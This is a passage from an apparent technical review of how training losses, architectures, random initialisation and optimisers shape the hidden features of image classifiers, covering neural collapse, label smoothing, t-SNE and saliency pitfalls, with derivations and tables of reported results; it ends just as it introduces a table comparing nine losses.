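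Networks with the same accuracy can still differ greatly in R². One of the losses in that study has a temperature, a number that controls how sharply the output probabilities favour the highest score. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 increased R² from 0.56 to 0.77, while accuracy on ImageNet was 77.6% at both settings. A result for a loss therefore applies to the particular settings used, and it is worth reporting results for several. The same is true of weight decay, which affected CKA in Shi and colleagues' linear network.

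Finally, the difference has to be larger than what a new seed could produce. Suppose five runs with cross-entropy give R² values of 0.28, 0.31, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.35 in an intermediate layer, and five with squared error give 0.29, 0.30, 0.32, 0.36 and 0.38 (also invented). The averages are 0.32 and 0.33, and this gap of 0.01 is no evidence that the loss matters, because runs with the same loss differ by far more. With only one run of each, squared error could have come out 0.10 higher or 0.06 lower, depending on the seeds.

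Because the uncertainty comes from the training runs, more seeds would make the averages more precise and could eventually reveal a small, consistent effect, but measuring more images from the same ten networks would not. For CKA, the baseline is the score between two runs with the same architecture and loss. If such runs score 0.85 with each other, a score of 0.84 between networks with different losses is almost no evidence that the loss affects the features.

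The spread between seeds can also be very small. For the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, Kornblith and colleagues report uncertainties of 0.0002 to 0.0006 on R² values averaged over eight runs, so a difference of 0.01 would be easy to detect in that setting.

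## What structure does an untrained network already show?

An untrained network has an architecture and random initial weights that no loss has changed. Any class separation in its hidden layers must therefore come from the images and from what the random layers do to them. This separation can be large; Rauber and colleagues' untrained perceptron scored 84% for class separation on MNIST.

### Angles after a random layer

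Take a very wide, fully connected layer without biases, whose weights are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero. Each unit computes its weighted sum z and outputs max(0, z), a function called ReLU. If θ is the angle between two inputs, then as Cho and Saul showed in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* (2009), the cosine of the angle between the layer's outputs is

cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π.

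For perpendicular inputs, θ = π/2 and the formula gives 1/π, or about 0.32. The random layer has made two unrelated inputs somewhat similar. This happens because ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A unit's two sums are independent, and if we scale them to a variance of 1, the average of max(0, z) is 0.399, so the average product of the two outputs is 0.399² = 0.159. The average squared output is 0.5, so the similarity is 0.159/0.5, or 0.32. Without ReLU, the average product would be zero because positive and negative products would cancel.

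The same formula applies to the new angle at each further layer. The table covers two pairs of inputs, one perpendicular and one with a cosine of 0.9 between them. All four inputs have the same length.

| Random layers | Cosine, perpendicular pair | Cosine, similar pair | Distance in the first pair ÷ distance in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 2.5 |
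| 3 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.7 |

With enough layers, both cosines approach 1 and all the activation vectors point in almost the same direction. The ratio of the pairs' distances also falls towards 1, so the pairs become harder to tell apart. But a larger cosine before a layer always gives a larger cosine after it, so in this idealised network every input keeps its nearest neighbours.

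### A plot of a deep untrained network

Plotting software usually hides the collapse of an untrained network's features into a single spot. PCA subtracts the average vector, and the program then stretches the axes to fill the page. t-SNE adapts its widths to the distances it receives, so shrinking all the distances by the same factor has no effect.

Suppose the images form clusters, with a cosine of 0.9 between any two images in the same cluster and 0 between images in different clusters. The silhouette score falls from 0.68 in the pixels to 0.41 after ten random layers, but t-SNE's objective stays the same. t-SNE ignores changes of scale and, as Bergam and colleagues showed with their impostor datasets, a constant added to every squared distance. When there are only two different distances, the ten layers change them only in these two ways. A t-SNE plot would therefore make the untrained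 network seem to have kept the clusters perfectly. Real images have many different distances, so the match would not be exact, but Rauber and colleagues' untrained perceptron did separate the digits almost as well as the raw pixels did.

Narrower networks behave less predictably. *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Jakub and Nica, 2023) derives how the angle θ between two inputs shrinks in layers of n units. Finite width makes the angle shrink faster with depth and adds random scatter, with a variance of about 8/n per layer in the logarithm of sin² θ for small angles. Over 30 layers of 256 units, that scatter typically changes the final angle by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. The systematic differences between pairs shrink with depth, so at some depth the scatter must start to reorder the neighbours. Beyond that depth, a t-SNE plot shows mainly the random weights. An untrained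 control therefore needs several seeds, especially if the network is deep and narrow.

Convolutional layers change angles much less than fully connected layers do. In *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs*, Nachum, Hazła and colleagues (2021) passed pairs of photographs and clothing pictures through one random convolutional layer with 100 filters. The cosines between paired images hardly changed, and a line fitted to the cosines before and after the layer had a slope of about 0.97. Most natural images contain large areas of nearly uniform brightness, and a small filter usually lies inside one of them. The filter's output is then the brightness multiplied by the sum of its weights, so it has the same sign for both images, and ReLU cannot create the extra overlap that it creates in a fully connected layer. For images of random noise, which have no such areas, the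 cosines followed Cho and Saul's formula. The small contraction on photographs still accumulates with depth.

Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's outputs over a batch of images, has the opposite effect. In *Batch Normalization Orthogonalizes Representations in Deep Random Networks*, Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach (2021) showed that the activation vectors of different inputs become nearly perpendicular with depth in random networks that use it, but increasingly aligned in those that don't. The proof covers networks without ReLU whose layers are wide compared with the batch, but Nachum and colleagues saw the same effect in convolutional networks with ReLU. If every image's vector is perpendicular to every other, two cats are as far apart as a cat and a truck. Depth can therefore weaken the class structure in both designs, by making all the images similar without batch normalisation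 and equally different with it.

### Classifying with random features

Random layers can also make the classes easier to separate with a linear classifier. In *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (2022), Amid, Anil and colleagues took a ResNet-18 (a small residual network) with random weights and a single output, and recorded that output for every image. They repeated this with 4,096 different sets of random weights, which gave each image 4,096 features, and trained a linear classifier on those features. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the classifier was right for 10.3% of test images. A linear classifier trained on the roughly 150,000 pixel values was right for 3.4%, and guessing would be right for 0.1%.

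Random features improve on raw pixels by making class information easier for a linear classifier to use, as deeper layers in a trained network do. This requires the nonlinear steps. On CIFAR-10, Amid and colleagues found that random features from every network they tried did better than the raw pixels, but a random linear projection of the pixels did not.

The choice of architecture also mattered. A shallow convolutional network gave the best random features on CIFAR-10, and replacing ReLU with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, gave worse features in all three networks tested. Making a perceptron deeper did not help. These differences arose without any training loss, but they describe an architecture averaged over thousands of random draws. Features from a single untrained network might do worse, because they all depend on the same random early layers.

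He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, tried to recover photographs from the activations of one untrained network, VGG-19. They started with an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels until it produced the same activations as the photograph. This worked for all 16 convolutional layers and gave better results than the trained version of the network. They could rarely recover even the outlines from the trained network's last pooling layer. They had selected random weights that reconstructed one picture of a monkey well, but unselected random weights also gave better reconstructions than the trained ones. Training evidently discards a good deal of visual detail, much as it partly suppressed colour in Hermann and Lampinen's shape classifiers.

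### Trained and untrained networks side by side

A layer can hold nearly all the detail of an image without grouping images by class. Arandjelović and Zisserman (2017), in *Look, Listen and Learn*, trained a network with one part for images and another for sound to judge whether a video frame and a one-second sound clip came from the same moment of the same video. This objective used no class labels. They tested both properties in the trained network and in an untrained network of the same design.

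In t-SNE plots of videos from 13 kinds of action, such as bowling or playing the violin, the trained network's features often clustered by action, while the untrained network's features showed no clusters. To check this without a plot, Arandjelović and Zisserman ran a clustering algorithm on the features for all 34 actions in the dataset and scored the result with normalised mutual information (NMI), which resembles AMI but is not corrected for chance. They also trained linear classifiers on features from an earlier layer to name the objects in ImageNet photographs and to recognise 50 kinds of sound.

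The table also includes an example from *Introduction to Computer Vision*, in which a small convolutional network learned to tell cats from cars. The textbook shows side-by-side t-SNE plots of the network's 16 penultimate-layer features before and after training, and counts how often a dot's nearest neighbour in the plot belongs to the same class.

| Test | Chance | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
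| Image features, linear classifier on ImageNet | 0.1% | 12.9% | 32.3% |
| Sound features, linear classifier on 50 sounds | 2% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| Image features, NMI of clusters and actions | 0.165 | 0.204 | 0.409 |
| Sound features, NMI of clusters and actions | 0.165 | 0.219 | 0.330 |
| Cats and cars, nearest dot has the same class | about 50% | 62% | 78% |

On sounds, a linear classifier on the untrained network's features reaches most of the trained network's accuracy, but the untrained network's clusters are only slightly better than chance. The tests used different layers and datasets, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, one would expect this gap if random layers keep class information without arranging the images by class. In that case, one could infer little from a plot without clusters about how much class information a linear classifier could recover.

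The textbook describes its untrained plot as having no visible structure, but 62% is above the 50% expected by chance with two equally common classes. A reader comparing the two plots by eye would probably miss this. The 78% for the trained network may also understate how well the layer separates the classes, because the network classified 86.5% of its test images correctly. Measuring neighbours among the 16 features instead of the two plot coordinates would show how much of the change happened in the layer.

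Amid and colleagues plotted CIFAR-10 images with TriMap, another neighbour embedding, and found similar clusters for a trained ResNet-18 and for a linear classifier trained on 10,240 random features. They trained the classifier with the labels of the plotted images, and plotted its output probabilities rather than the features themselves. The plot is evidence that random features can support such clusters, but not that an untrained network forms them.

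### The same test for saliency maps

Saliency maps can also show structure that doesn't come from training. A saliency map highlights the pixels of an image that matter most for a classifier's output, and people often judge these maps by whether they look sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back, and checked whether the maps changed. Maps based on the plain gradient (how much the class score changes when each pixel changes slightly) did change. But maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, stayed almost the same even when no trained weights were left. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

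Two other methods were harder to judge because their maps still showed the outline of a bird after randomisation, even though the positive and negative values no longer matched the originals. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that visual inspection is a poor way to tell whether a map depends on what the network has learned. Likewise, if a plot of hidden features looks the same with random weights, its clusters are not evidence that training produced them.

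Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training images, and compared their saliency maps with those of normally trained networks. Training on shuffled labels is a useful second control for feature plots because the weights adapt to the same images under the same loss, but the labels have no relation to what the images show. If new test images form a cluster after training on true labels but not after training on shuffled ones, the cluster depends on that relation. Comparison with an untrained network can't separate this dependence from the other effects of training.

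Critics have since shown that the randomisation test is easy to overinterpret. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, note that a map of pure noise would pass, because it changes every time. A good map may also fail to change much, because the test randomises the network from the output layer down. The early layers keep their trained weights until the last steps and continue to filter out the same parts of the image. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label.

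A feature plot, such as one made with t-SNE, can look different after training only because the random seed changed, or look the same even though the network has changed in ways the plot doesn't show.

### Interpreting the comparison

On MNIST, the score is 84 before training and 98 after. Training may have replaced the original arrangement of features with a different one that also separates the digits, so subtracting the scores doesn't show how much of the final result comes from the untrained structure. Computing CKA between the same layer before and after training would help to tell whether the original arrangement survived.

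Training introduces the loss, the labels, the training images and the optimiser all at once, so comparing a trained network with an untrained one can't isolate the effect of the loss. Kornblith and colleagues' study of nine losses and a later comparison of 162 models therefore use untrained networks only as a baseline, alongside many trained ones.

The architecture can also affect features by shaping what the network can learn, which an untrained network can't show. Amid and colleagues found that architectures with better random features were often, but not always, more accurate after training. Removing ResNet-18's skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, made its random features worse but left its accuracy after training about the same.

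The untrained network has to run in the same mode as the trained network it is compared with. Batch normalisation normally uses the current batch during training and stored averages afterwards. In an untrained network, the stored values are still a mean of 0 and a scale of 1, so using them has no effect. As expected, Amid and colleagues found that removing batch normalisation made no difference to random features. But if an analyst leaves the untrained network in training mode, batch normalisation is active and can push the images towards the perpendicular arrangement that Daneshmand and colleagues described.

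## How does the loss shape the features next to the output?

The effect of the loss should be easiest to see in the penultimate layer, because only one set of weighted sums separates its activation vectors from the class scores. Some researchers give this layer just two units. Each activation vector is then a pair of numbers that can be plotted directly, without the distortion that a projection or neighbour embedding can introduce.

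### Why cross-entropy produces rays

In *Crystal Loss and Quality Pooling for Unconstrained Face Verification and Recognition* (2018), Ranjan, Bansal and colleagues trained a convolutional network of this kind on MNIST. With ordinary cross-entropy, the activation vectors for each digit's test images formed a long lobe pointing away from the origin, and some of the vectors were about 150 units long.

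This shape follows from how the last layer computes its scores. Without biases, the score for class k is

z_k = w_k · x = ‖w_k‖ ‖x‖ cos θ_k,

where x is the activation vector, w_k is the class's list of weights (its class vector) and θ_k is the angle between them. Suppose x has length r and points in the direction u. The probability of the correct class c is then

p_c = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k≠c} exp(−r (w_c − w_k) · u)).

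If the network classifies the image correctly, w_c · u is larger than every other w_k · u, so all the exponentials shrink as r grows. Making the vector longer without changing its direction therefore lowers the loss, though no finite length brings the loss to zero. For a misclassified image, at least one exponential grows with r, and a long enough vector raises the loss.

The first two columns of probabilities are for a layer with ten class vectors of length 1, spaced 36 degrees apart around a circle. The last column is for a wider layer in which all ten class vectors are equally far apart.

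| Length of x | Two units, x along its class vector | Two units, x 10 degrees off | Wider layer, x along its class vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.9999 |
| 50 | 0.9999 | 0.987 | above 0.9999 |

A longer feature vector can make up for a poor direction. A vector 10 degrees off its class vector gets a probability of 0.987 at length 50 and 0.9998 at length 100. Each class has the highest probability within 18 degrees of its class vector, and cross-entropy sets no target length there. Images of the same digit can therefore end up at very different distances from the origin and at somewhat different angles, forming a lobe instead of a compact cluster.

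The length can also carry information about the image. In a face-recognition network trained with cross-entropy, Ranjan and colleagues found that clear frontal faces had long activation vectors, while blurry faces and extreme poses had short ones. When they divided the faces into three groups by length (under 90, 90 to 150, and over 150), the network was worst at matching pairs in which both vectors were short.

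### Other losses in a two-unit layer

Ranjan and colleagues then changed the loss. Their crystal loss is cross-entropy with every activation vector rescaled to the same length α before the scores are computed:

z = α x / ‖x‖.

Since vector length no longer affects the loss, training can reduce the loss only by improving the vectors' directions or the final weights. The lobes became thinner but remained lobes rather than arcs of a circle, because the plot shows the vectors before rescaling. Distance from the origin in that plot does not affect the scores.

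Another way to change the shape is to penalise distance from a class centre. Qi and Su (2017), in *Contrastive-Center Loss for Deep Neural Networks*, compared two penalties of this kind on a similar network. Center loss, an earlier method, adds

½ Σ_i ‖x_i − c_{y_i}‖²

to the cross-entropy, multiplied by a weight that sets its strength. Here c_{y_i} is a centre for the class of image i, which the program updates during training. Qi and Su's own penalty divides each squared distance by the sum of the squared distances to all the other centres:

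½ Σ_i ‖x_i − c_{y_i}‖² / (Σ_{j≠y_i} ‖x_i − c_j‖² + 1).

| Loss | Experiment | MNIST test images in the two-unit layer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Ranjan and colleagues | Wide lobes, up to about 150 long | 98.88% |
| Crystal loss | Ranjan and colleagues | Thinner lobes | 99.05% |
| Cross-entropy | Qi and Su | Separate classes with a large spread | 98.80% |
| With center loss | Qi and Su | Compact classes, centres 10 to 15 from the middle | 98.94% |
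| With contrastive-center loss | Qi and Su | Compact classes, centres about 50 from the middle | 99.17% |

In each experiment the architecture and images stayed the same, so the loss is the most likely cause of the different shapes. The differences in accuracy are small. Qi and Su's best network classified 37 more of the 10,000 test images correctly than their worst, and their accuracy table doesn't show how much the results varied over repeat runs.

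The distances between centres, 15 and 50, may differ partly because of overall scale, although Qi and Su interpret the larger distance as better class separation. Doubling all the coordinates multiplies the center loss by four, which limits how far the clusters can move outward. The contrastive-center loss hardly changes, because its numerator and denominator grow together. A difference in scale would not affect R², the share of variance between classes, but R² can't be calculated because Qi and Su don't report the spread within each class.

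Bontonou, Lassance and colleagues (2019), in *Introducing Graph Smoothness Loss for Training Deep Learning Architectures*, replaced cross-entropy altogether. Their loss adds up

exp(−α ‖f_i − f_j‖)

over neighbouring images i and j from different classes, where f is the network's output and α is a fixed constant. With α = 2, a pair at distance 1 adds 0.135 and a pair at distance 3 adds 0.002. Pairs from the same class add nothing. On CIFAR-10, with two numbers per image and a residual network as the common architecture, this loss produced clumps where cross-entropy produced lines.

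The graph smoothness loss does not directly pull images of the same class together. The clumps probably depend partly on batch normalisation, which Bontonou and colleagues applied to the two outputs. It limits the total spread, so classes can move apart only if each takes up less room. The researchers usually rescale each output vector to length 1 instead, but with two outputs this would have confined every point to a circle.

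The two networks also differ in more than the loss. The two plotted numbers are the final output of the graph-smoothness network, but in the cross-entropy network they come from a narrow hidden layer followed by a classifier. The plots use training images, so they don't show whether new images would form the same clumps.

### What the narrow layer contributes

A two-unit layer avoids the distortions of a plotting method, but it is an unusual architecture that also affects the features. If ten class vectors share a circle, each has two close neighbours. For an activation vector along its own class vector, the correct class's score exceeds the next highest by only 0.19 per unit of length. With at least nine units, all ten class vectors can be about 96 degrees apart, and this lead is 1.11 per unit of length. In the example above, a vector of length 10 in the wider layer is therefore as good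 as one of length 50 in the two-unit layer. Having only two units probably contributes to the extreme lengths in Ranjan and colleagues' plot.

The ring also gives the classes an order. PCA can draw a misleading ring from ten classes that are all equally far apart. Here the ring really is in the layer, but only because the layer is so narrow. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (2023) describes the best arrangement when there are more classes than dimensions plus one. This arrangement, called a "softmax code", maximizes the smallest distance between any class and the region spanned by the others, which on a circle means even spacing. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) likewise reports that features still collapse to single points when there are too few dimensions for all classes to be equally far apart, but that the points form other geometric figures.

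The function each unit applies also affects where the features can lie. Qi and Su used a variant of ReLU that scales negative sums down instead of setting them to zero. If both penultimate units applied ordinary ReLU, neither coordinate could be negative, and the features for all ten digits would lie in one quarter of the plane.

Some losses set a margin that a two-unit layer can't meet. In *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018) rescale the activation and class vectors to length 1, so each class's score depends only on the cosine of the angle between them. They then subtract a margin m from the correct class's cosine, so that cosine must exceed the others by m. With ten classes evenly spaced in a plane, the largest possible lead is 0.19, so a margin of 0.2 can't be met. In three dimensions, ten directions can be about 66 degrees apart, which allows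 a lead of about 0.6.

Wang and colleagues plotted Fashion-MNIST features from a layer of three units, and a larger margin made the classes tighter. They rescaled every activation vector to length 1 before plotting, including those from networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy. This puts every point on a sphere, so the plots can't show rays, whatever the loss.

### Label smoothing in ordinary layers

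Label smoothing has a visible effect in layers of normal width. With ten classes and a smoothing factor of 0.1, the loss is lowest when the output matches the smoothed targets of 0.91 and 0.01, which requires the correct logit to exceed every other logit by

ln(0.91 / 0.01) = 4.5.

Label smoothing sets a finite target for the correct class's lead over the incorrect classes, and a larger lead raises the loss. This removes the incentive for ever longer feature vectors. Label smoothing also favours equal scores for all the incorrect classes. Ordinary cross-entropy has no such target and allows the incorrect scores to differ widely.

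Müller and colleagues tested this on three combinations of architecture and dataset, using planes through three class templates.

| Network and images | Accuracy, ordinary labels | Accuracy, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 86.8% | 86.7% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 72.1% | 72.7% |
| Inception-v4, ImageNet | 80.9% | 80.9% |

The clusters also tightened in the other two networks, as they had in AlexNet, and in all three the clusters of clearly different classes formed nearly regular triangles. On CIFAR-100, where the plotted classes were beavers, dolphins and otters, the projected values were much smaller with smoothing, as expected from the limit on the logits.

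The plots looked different when Müller and colleagues used two similar ImageNet classes, toy poodles and miniature poodles, along with a fish, the tench. With ordinary labels, the poodles formed neighbouring round clusters, and some images lay between the poodles and the fish. With label smoothing, the poodles lay along an arc. Every poodle was about equally far from the tench template, but the two breeds were still hard to separate, even among the training images. The similarity between the breeds affected the plot under both losses.

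Smoothing also seems to remove information about how each image resembles the other classes. In one experiment, Müller and colleagues trained a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher" on MNIST. Smoothing reduced the teacher's error from 0.67% to 0.59% but raised the student's from 0.74% to 0.91%. This fits the plots, since a teacher that gives every 3 nearly the same output has less to tell a student about individual 3s. (The first teacher used dropout, which the second did not, so smoothing was not the only difference.)

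Müller and colleagues conclude that the effect does not depend on the architecture, dataset or accuracy. Their results support this for the direction of the effect, which was the same in all three networks. They did not measure its size, and they tested each dataset with only one architecture, so the effect could still be larger in some networks than in others.

### Neural collapse

Long training can produce tight, equally spaced classes without label smoothing. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied networks that continued training after they already classified almost every training image correctly. They found that four properties emerged together, which they named neural collapse:

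1. The activation vectors of each class shrink towards their average, so the variation within classes approaches zero.
2. Measured from the overall average, the class averages approach equal lengths and equal angles. For C classes, the cosine between any two is −1/(C − 1).
3. The final layer's class vectors point in the same directions as these class averages.
4. The classifier's choice becomes the class with the nearest average.

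The cosine in the second property is the lowest that all pairs can share. If m_1 to m_C are vectors of length 1, the squared length of their sum can't be negative, so

‖m_1 + … + m_C‖² = C + C(C − 1) × (average cosine) ≥ 0.

The average cosine is therefore at least −1/(C − 1). For ten classes, this bound is −1/9, which corresponds to the 96 degrees mentioned earlier. The class averages form a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of an equilateral triangle.

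Papyan and colleagues trained three types of convolutional network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using cross-entropy, weight decay and classes of equal size. Most of the 480 models differed only in learning rate. For each of the 21 combinations of network type and dataset, they analysed the model with the lowest final test error. In all 21, within-class variation fell and the angles became more equal, and both trends continued after training error was practically zero.

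These results show that the arrangement is common to several architectures and datasets. Papyan and colleagues used only cross-entropy, so the results don't show that this loss is responsible for the arrangement.

Full collapse would give an R² of 1. It would also make linear CKA between two networks equal to 1, because both would arrange the training images as the same simplex, apart from rotation and scale. Neither score could then distinguish networks trained with different losses. But trained networks can be far from full collapse. Kornblith and colleagues' ImageNet network, for example, had an R² of 0.56.

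### Why different losses can share an end state

Zhou, You and colleagues (2022) argue in *Are All Losses Created Equal* that the common losses cross-entropy, label smoothing, squared error and focal loss all lead to the same arrangement of features. Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p_c)^γ, where p_c is the probability the network gives the correct class, so images it already classifies correctly with high confidence count for less. With γ = 3 and p_c = 0.9, the factor is 0.001.

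The proof uses an idealised model in which training can set every penultimate-layer activation vector to any value. Training minimises the loss plus penalties on the sizes of the activation vectors, the final weights and the biases.

The first step is to bound the loss from below. For an image of class c, cross-entropy can be written as

ln(1 + Σ_{k≠c} exp(z_k − z_c)).

For a given average of the differences z_k − z_c, the cross-entropy loss is smallest when the differences are all equal. With two incorrect classes, for example, differences of −2 and −6 give a loss of 0.129, while −4 and −4 give 0.036. Label smoothing and focal loss have similar lower bounds, which they also reach when all the incorrect scores are equal.

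The penalties then limit how large the differences can become. Zhou and colleagues prove that a network gets equal incorrect scores for every class with the smallest penalty when it places all the activation vectors of a class at one point, arranges the points as a simplex and aligns the final weights with them. Earlier proofs cover squared error, which has a different form.

For cross-entropy and label smoothing, Zhou and colleagues show that the idealised problem has no inferior local minima that could keep gradient descent from reaching the shared minimum. For focal loss, they prove this only in the region where the correct class has a probability of at least 0.21, but in their experiments with the idealised model, gradient descent reached the shared minimum from every random start.

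The theorem requires equal-sized classes and a layer with more units than there are classes, so it doesn't apply to the two-unit networks. It also assumes that the earlier layers can produce any features, which leaves the architecture before the penultimate layer out of the model. The proof therefore can't show that the architecture is irrelevant.

Experiments on real networks partly fill this gap. Zhou and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 800 epochs with each of the four losses. The measures of collapse became small with all four, and the test accuracies were nearly the same. When they made the network narrower or shortened the training, the accuracies sometimes differed noticeably between losses.

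### Different plots before the end

Two losses with the same end state can approach it at different speeds. For one image, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the activation vector is

Σ_{k≠c} p_k (w_k − w_c).

Every term in the cross-entropy gradient contains the probability of an incorrect class, so the gradient almost vanishes once the network is confident. Activation vectors of length 50 and 100 can then both have almost no loss, so the loss does little to bring them together. With squared error, if the target score is 1, a vector that scores 2 has an error of 1, and the loss pulls it back. Given enough units, squared error therefore favours a particular point for each class, while cross-entropy favours a direction.

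In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) trained a perceptron with five hidden layers on MNIST and measured the within-class variance divided by the between-class variance. With cross-entropy alone, this ratio stayed above 0.076 for 600 epochs, although training accuracy reached 100% by epoch 10. In a run that switched to squared error after 200 epochs, the ratio fell to 0.0097 by epoch 310. In terms of standard deviations, the spread within classes fell from more than 27% of the spread between classes to about 10%, which would be easy to see in a linear plot. The average length of the activation vectors also fell, from about 27 early in training to 1.06.

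Collapse is not always this slow with cross-entropy. Papyan and colleagues observed much stronger collapse with the same loss, but in convolutional networks and with a different optimiser and weight decay. Rupa's result shows that the loss can make a large difference in one setting after a practical amount of training.

Label smoothing can also speed up collapse. In *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024) trained residual networks for 800 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a third image collection, with a smoothing factor of 0.05. Within-class variation fell faster with smoothing and ended lower. The classes also came closer to a simplex, even when the researchers compared the two losses at equal within-class variation, which suggests that smoothing does more than speed up the same process. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the way smoothing favours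 equal scores for the incorrect classes. They also proved that, in the idealised model, smoothing makes the curvature of the loss around the minimum vary less between directions, so gradient descent converges faster.

Collapsed networks can still differ in the size of their features. In Rupa's experiments on MNIST, the average activation vector at collapse had a length of about 1.05 in the perceptron and 5.87 in a residual network. The gap remained when both used the same optimiser. On Fashion-MNIST, the lengths were much closer, at 1.37 and 1.68, though the criterion for collapse was looser for the perceptron there. The effect of architecture on scale therefore seems to depend strongly on the dataset. A plot with rescaled axes would hide these differences.

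A feature plot also depends on whether it shows training or test images. Neural collapse describes the features of training images, and *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that the collapse did not extend to test images for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It also describes settings in which stronger collapse on training images coincided with worse test performance. Two losses could therefore give almost identical plots of training images but different plots of new ones.

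### Weight decay and the optimiser

The usual proofs of a shared end state depend on weight decay or a similar penalty. Without one, cross-entropy can always be reduced by making correctly classified vectors longer, so it has no finite minimum. Ordinary training can also preserve an imbalance in the final weights. For an image with activation vector h, the gradient for class vector w_k is

(p_k − y_k) h,

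where y_k is the target, 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities and the targets both add up to 1, so these gradients cancel when added over all the classes. Plain gradient descent on cross-entropy therefore never changes the sum of the class vectors. In a collapsed network that sum is zero, but random initial weights almost never add up to zero.

Weight decay removes the imbalance by shrinking the weights a little at each step. With a learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step multiplies the sum by (1 − ηλ). At η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the sum takes 20,000 steps to shrink to 37% of its original size.

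In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used this sum to test how collapse depends on the optimiser. They trained small VGG and residual networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 in about 3,900 runs, varying the optimiser, learning rate, momentum and weight decay. In practice, strong collapse required weight decay. They note that earlier work found collapse without weight decay in an idealised model, so networks trained without it might still collapse after unlimited training.

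The way an optimiser applies weight decay also affects these features. The original Adam optimiser adds weight decay to the gradient, then rescales the result separately for each weight. AdamW, a popular variant, shrinks the weights in a separate step. On Fashion-MNIST, a residual network trained with Adam ended with a within-class variation score of 0.04, compared with 0.20 for AdamW. The misalignment between class averages and final weights was 0.29 with Adam and 0.78 with AdamW.

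AdamW reduced within-class variation by 97% from its initial level, so a plot could show ten well-separated clusters even though the full simplex had not formed. Zhao and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of AdamW, the sum of the class vectors does not go to zero. This rules out the full simplex but not tight clusters.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) gave 0.05 when weight decay was part of the gradient and 0.26 when it was separate. In theory, the sum of the class vectors goes to zero in both cases. The difference probably comes from momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. Momentum of 0.9 makes weight decay about ten times as strong when it is part of the gradient.

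In another comparison, two runs differed only in momentum (0.7 and 0.9) and reached almost the same training loss, but their measures of collapse differed considerably. If two plots come from networks trained with different losses and different optimisers, the optimiser could explain why one has tighter clusters.

Too much weight decay also prevents collapse. In Rupa's perceptron, the variance ratio fell below 0.01 with weight decay of 0.00001, 0.00005 and 0.0001, but stalled at about 0.03 when weight decay was 0.0005. In another test, Rupa multiplied the last hidden layer's weights by 0.3 or 3 before the squared-error phase. The average length of the activation vectors returned to the same value in both cases, which is good evidence that the loss and weight decay together control that length.

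### Proofs for complete networks

Recent proofs include the layers that the idealised model leaves out. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) gave the first proof that gradient descent on a complete deep network makes the variation within classes almost disappear. The proof covers squared error with weight decay.

The network must end in at least two linear layers, which compute weighted sums without applying a function such as ReLU. Suppose it has learned to give nearly the same output for every training image of a class. The penultimate activation vectors of those images can then differ only in directions that the final weights map to almost zero. But weight decay balances the weights of neighbouring linear layers, so the layer before the final one produces almost nothing in those directions. The activation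 vectors must therefore nearly coincide.

The proof also requires a first layer with at least as many units as there are training images, later layers that don't get wider, a smooth activation function and suitable initial weights. Few practical networks meet all these conditions. Jacot and colleagues need further assumptions, such as a solution close to the best possible one, to prove that the class averages also become nearly perpendicular and align with the final weights. Perpendicular averages of equal length form a simplex once the overall average is subtracted.

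Hong and Ling (2024), in *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, studied smaller ReLU networks with cross-entropy or squared error. They asked whether the optimal solution is collapsed, not whether gradient descent finds it, and they penalised large activations instead of using ordinary weight decay. With one hidden layer, whether collapse is optimal depends on the number of input dimensions, the number of images and how distinct the classes are relative to the noise. Making that layer wider does not guarantee collapse. With two hidden layers, collapse is optimal if the first is wide enough. An extra layer can therefore change the optimal features even when the images and the loss stay the same.

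## How far back from the output does the loss leave a mark?

Changing the loss can visibly reshape the penultimate layer. The most direct test of whether it also reshapes earlier layers is Kornblith and colleagues' study of nine losses. They trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each loss, using the same images, labels and optimiser. Apart from the loss, only the length of training varied, from 146 to 196 epochs, because they tuned it separately for each loss.

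### Nine losses on one architecture

The table lists the nine losses in order of class separation, measured by R² in the penultimate layer. The baseline is ordinary cross-entropy. For the transfer test in the last column, Kornblith and colleagues trained a linear probe on each network's penultimate features to recognise the 196 kinds of car in another dataset, Stanford Cars.

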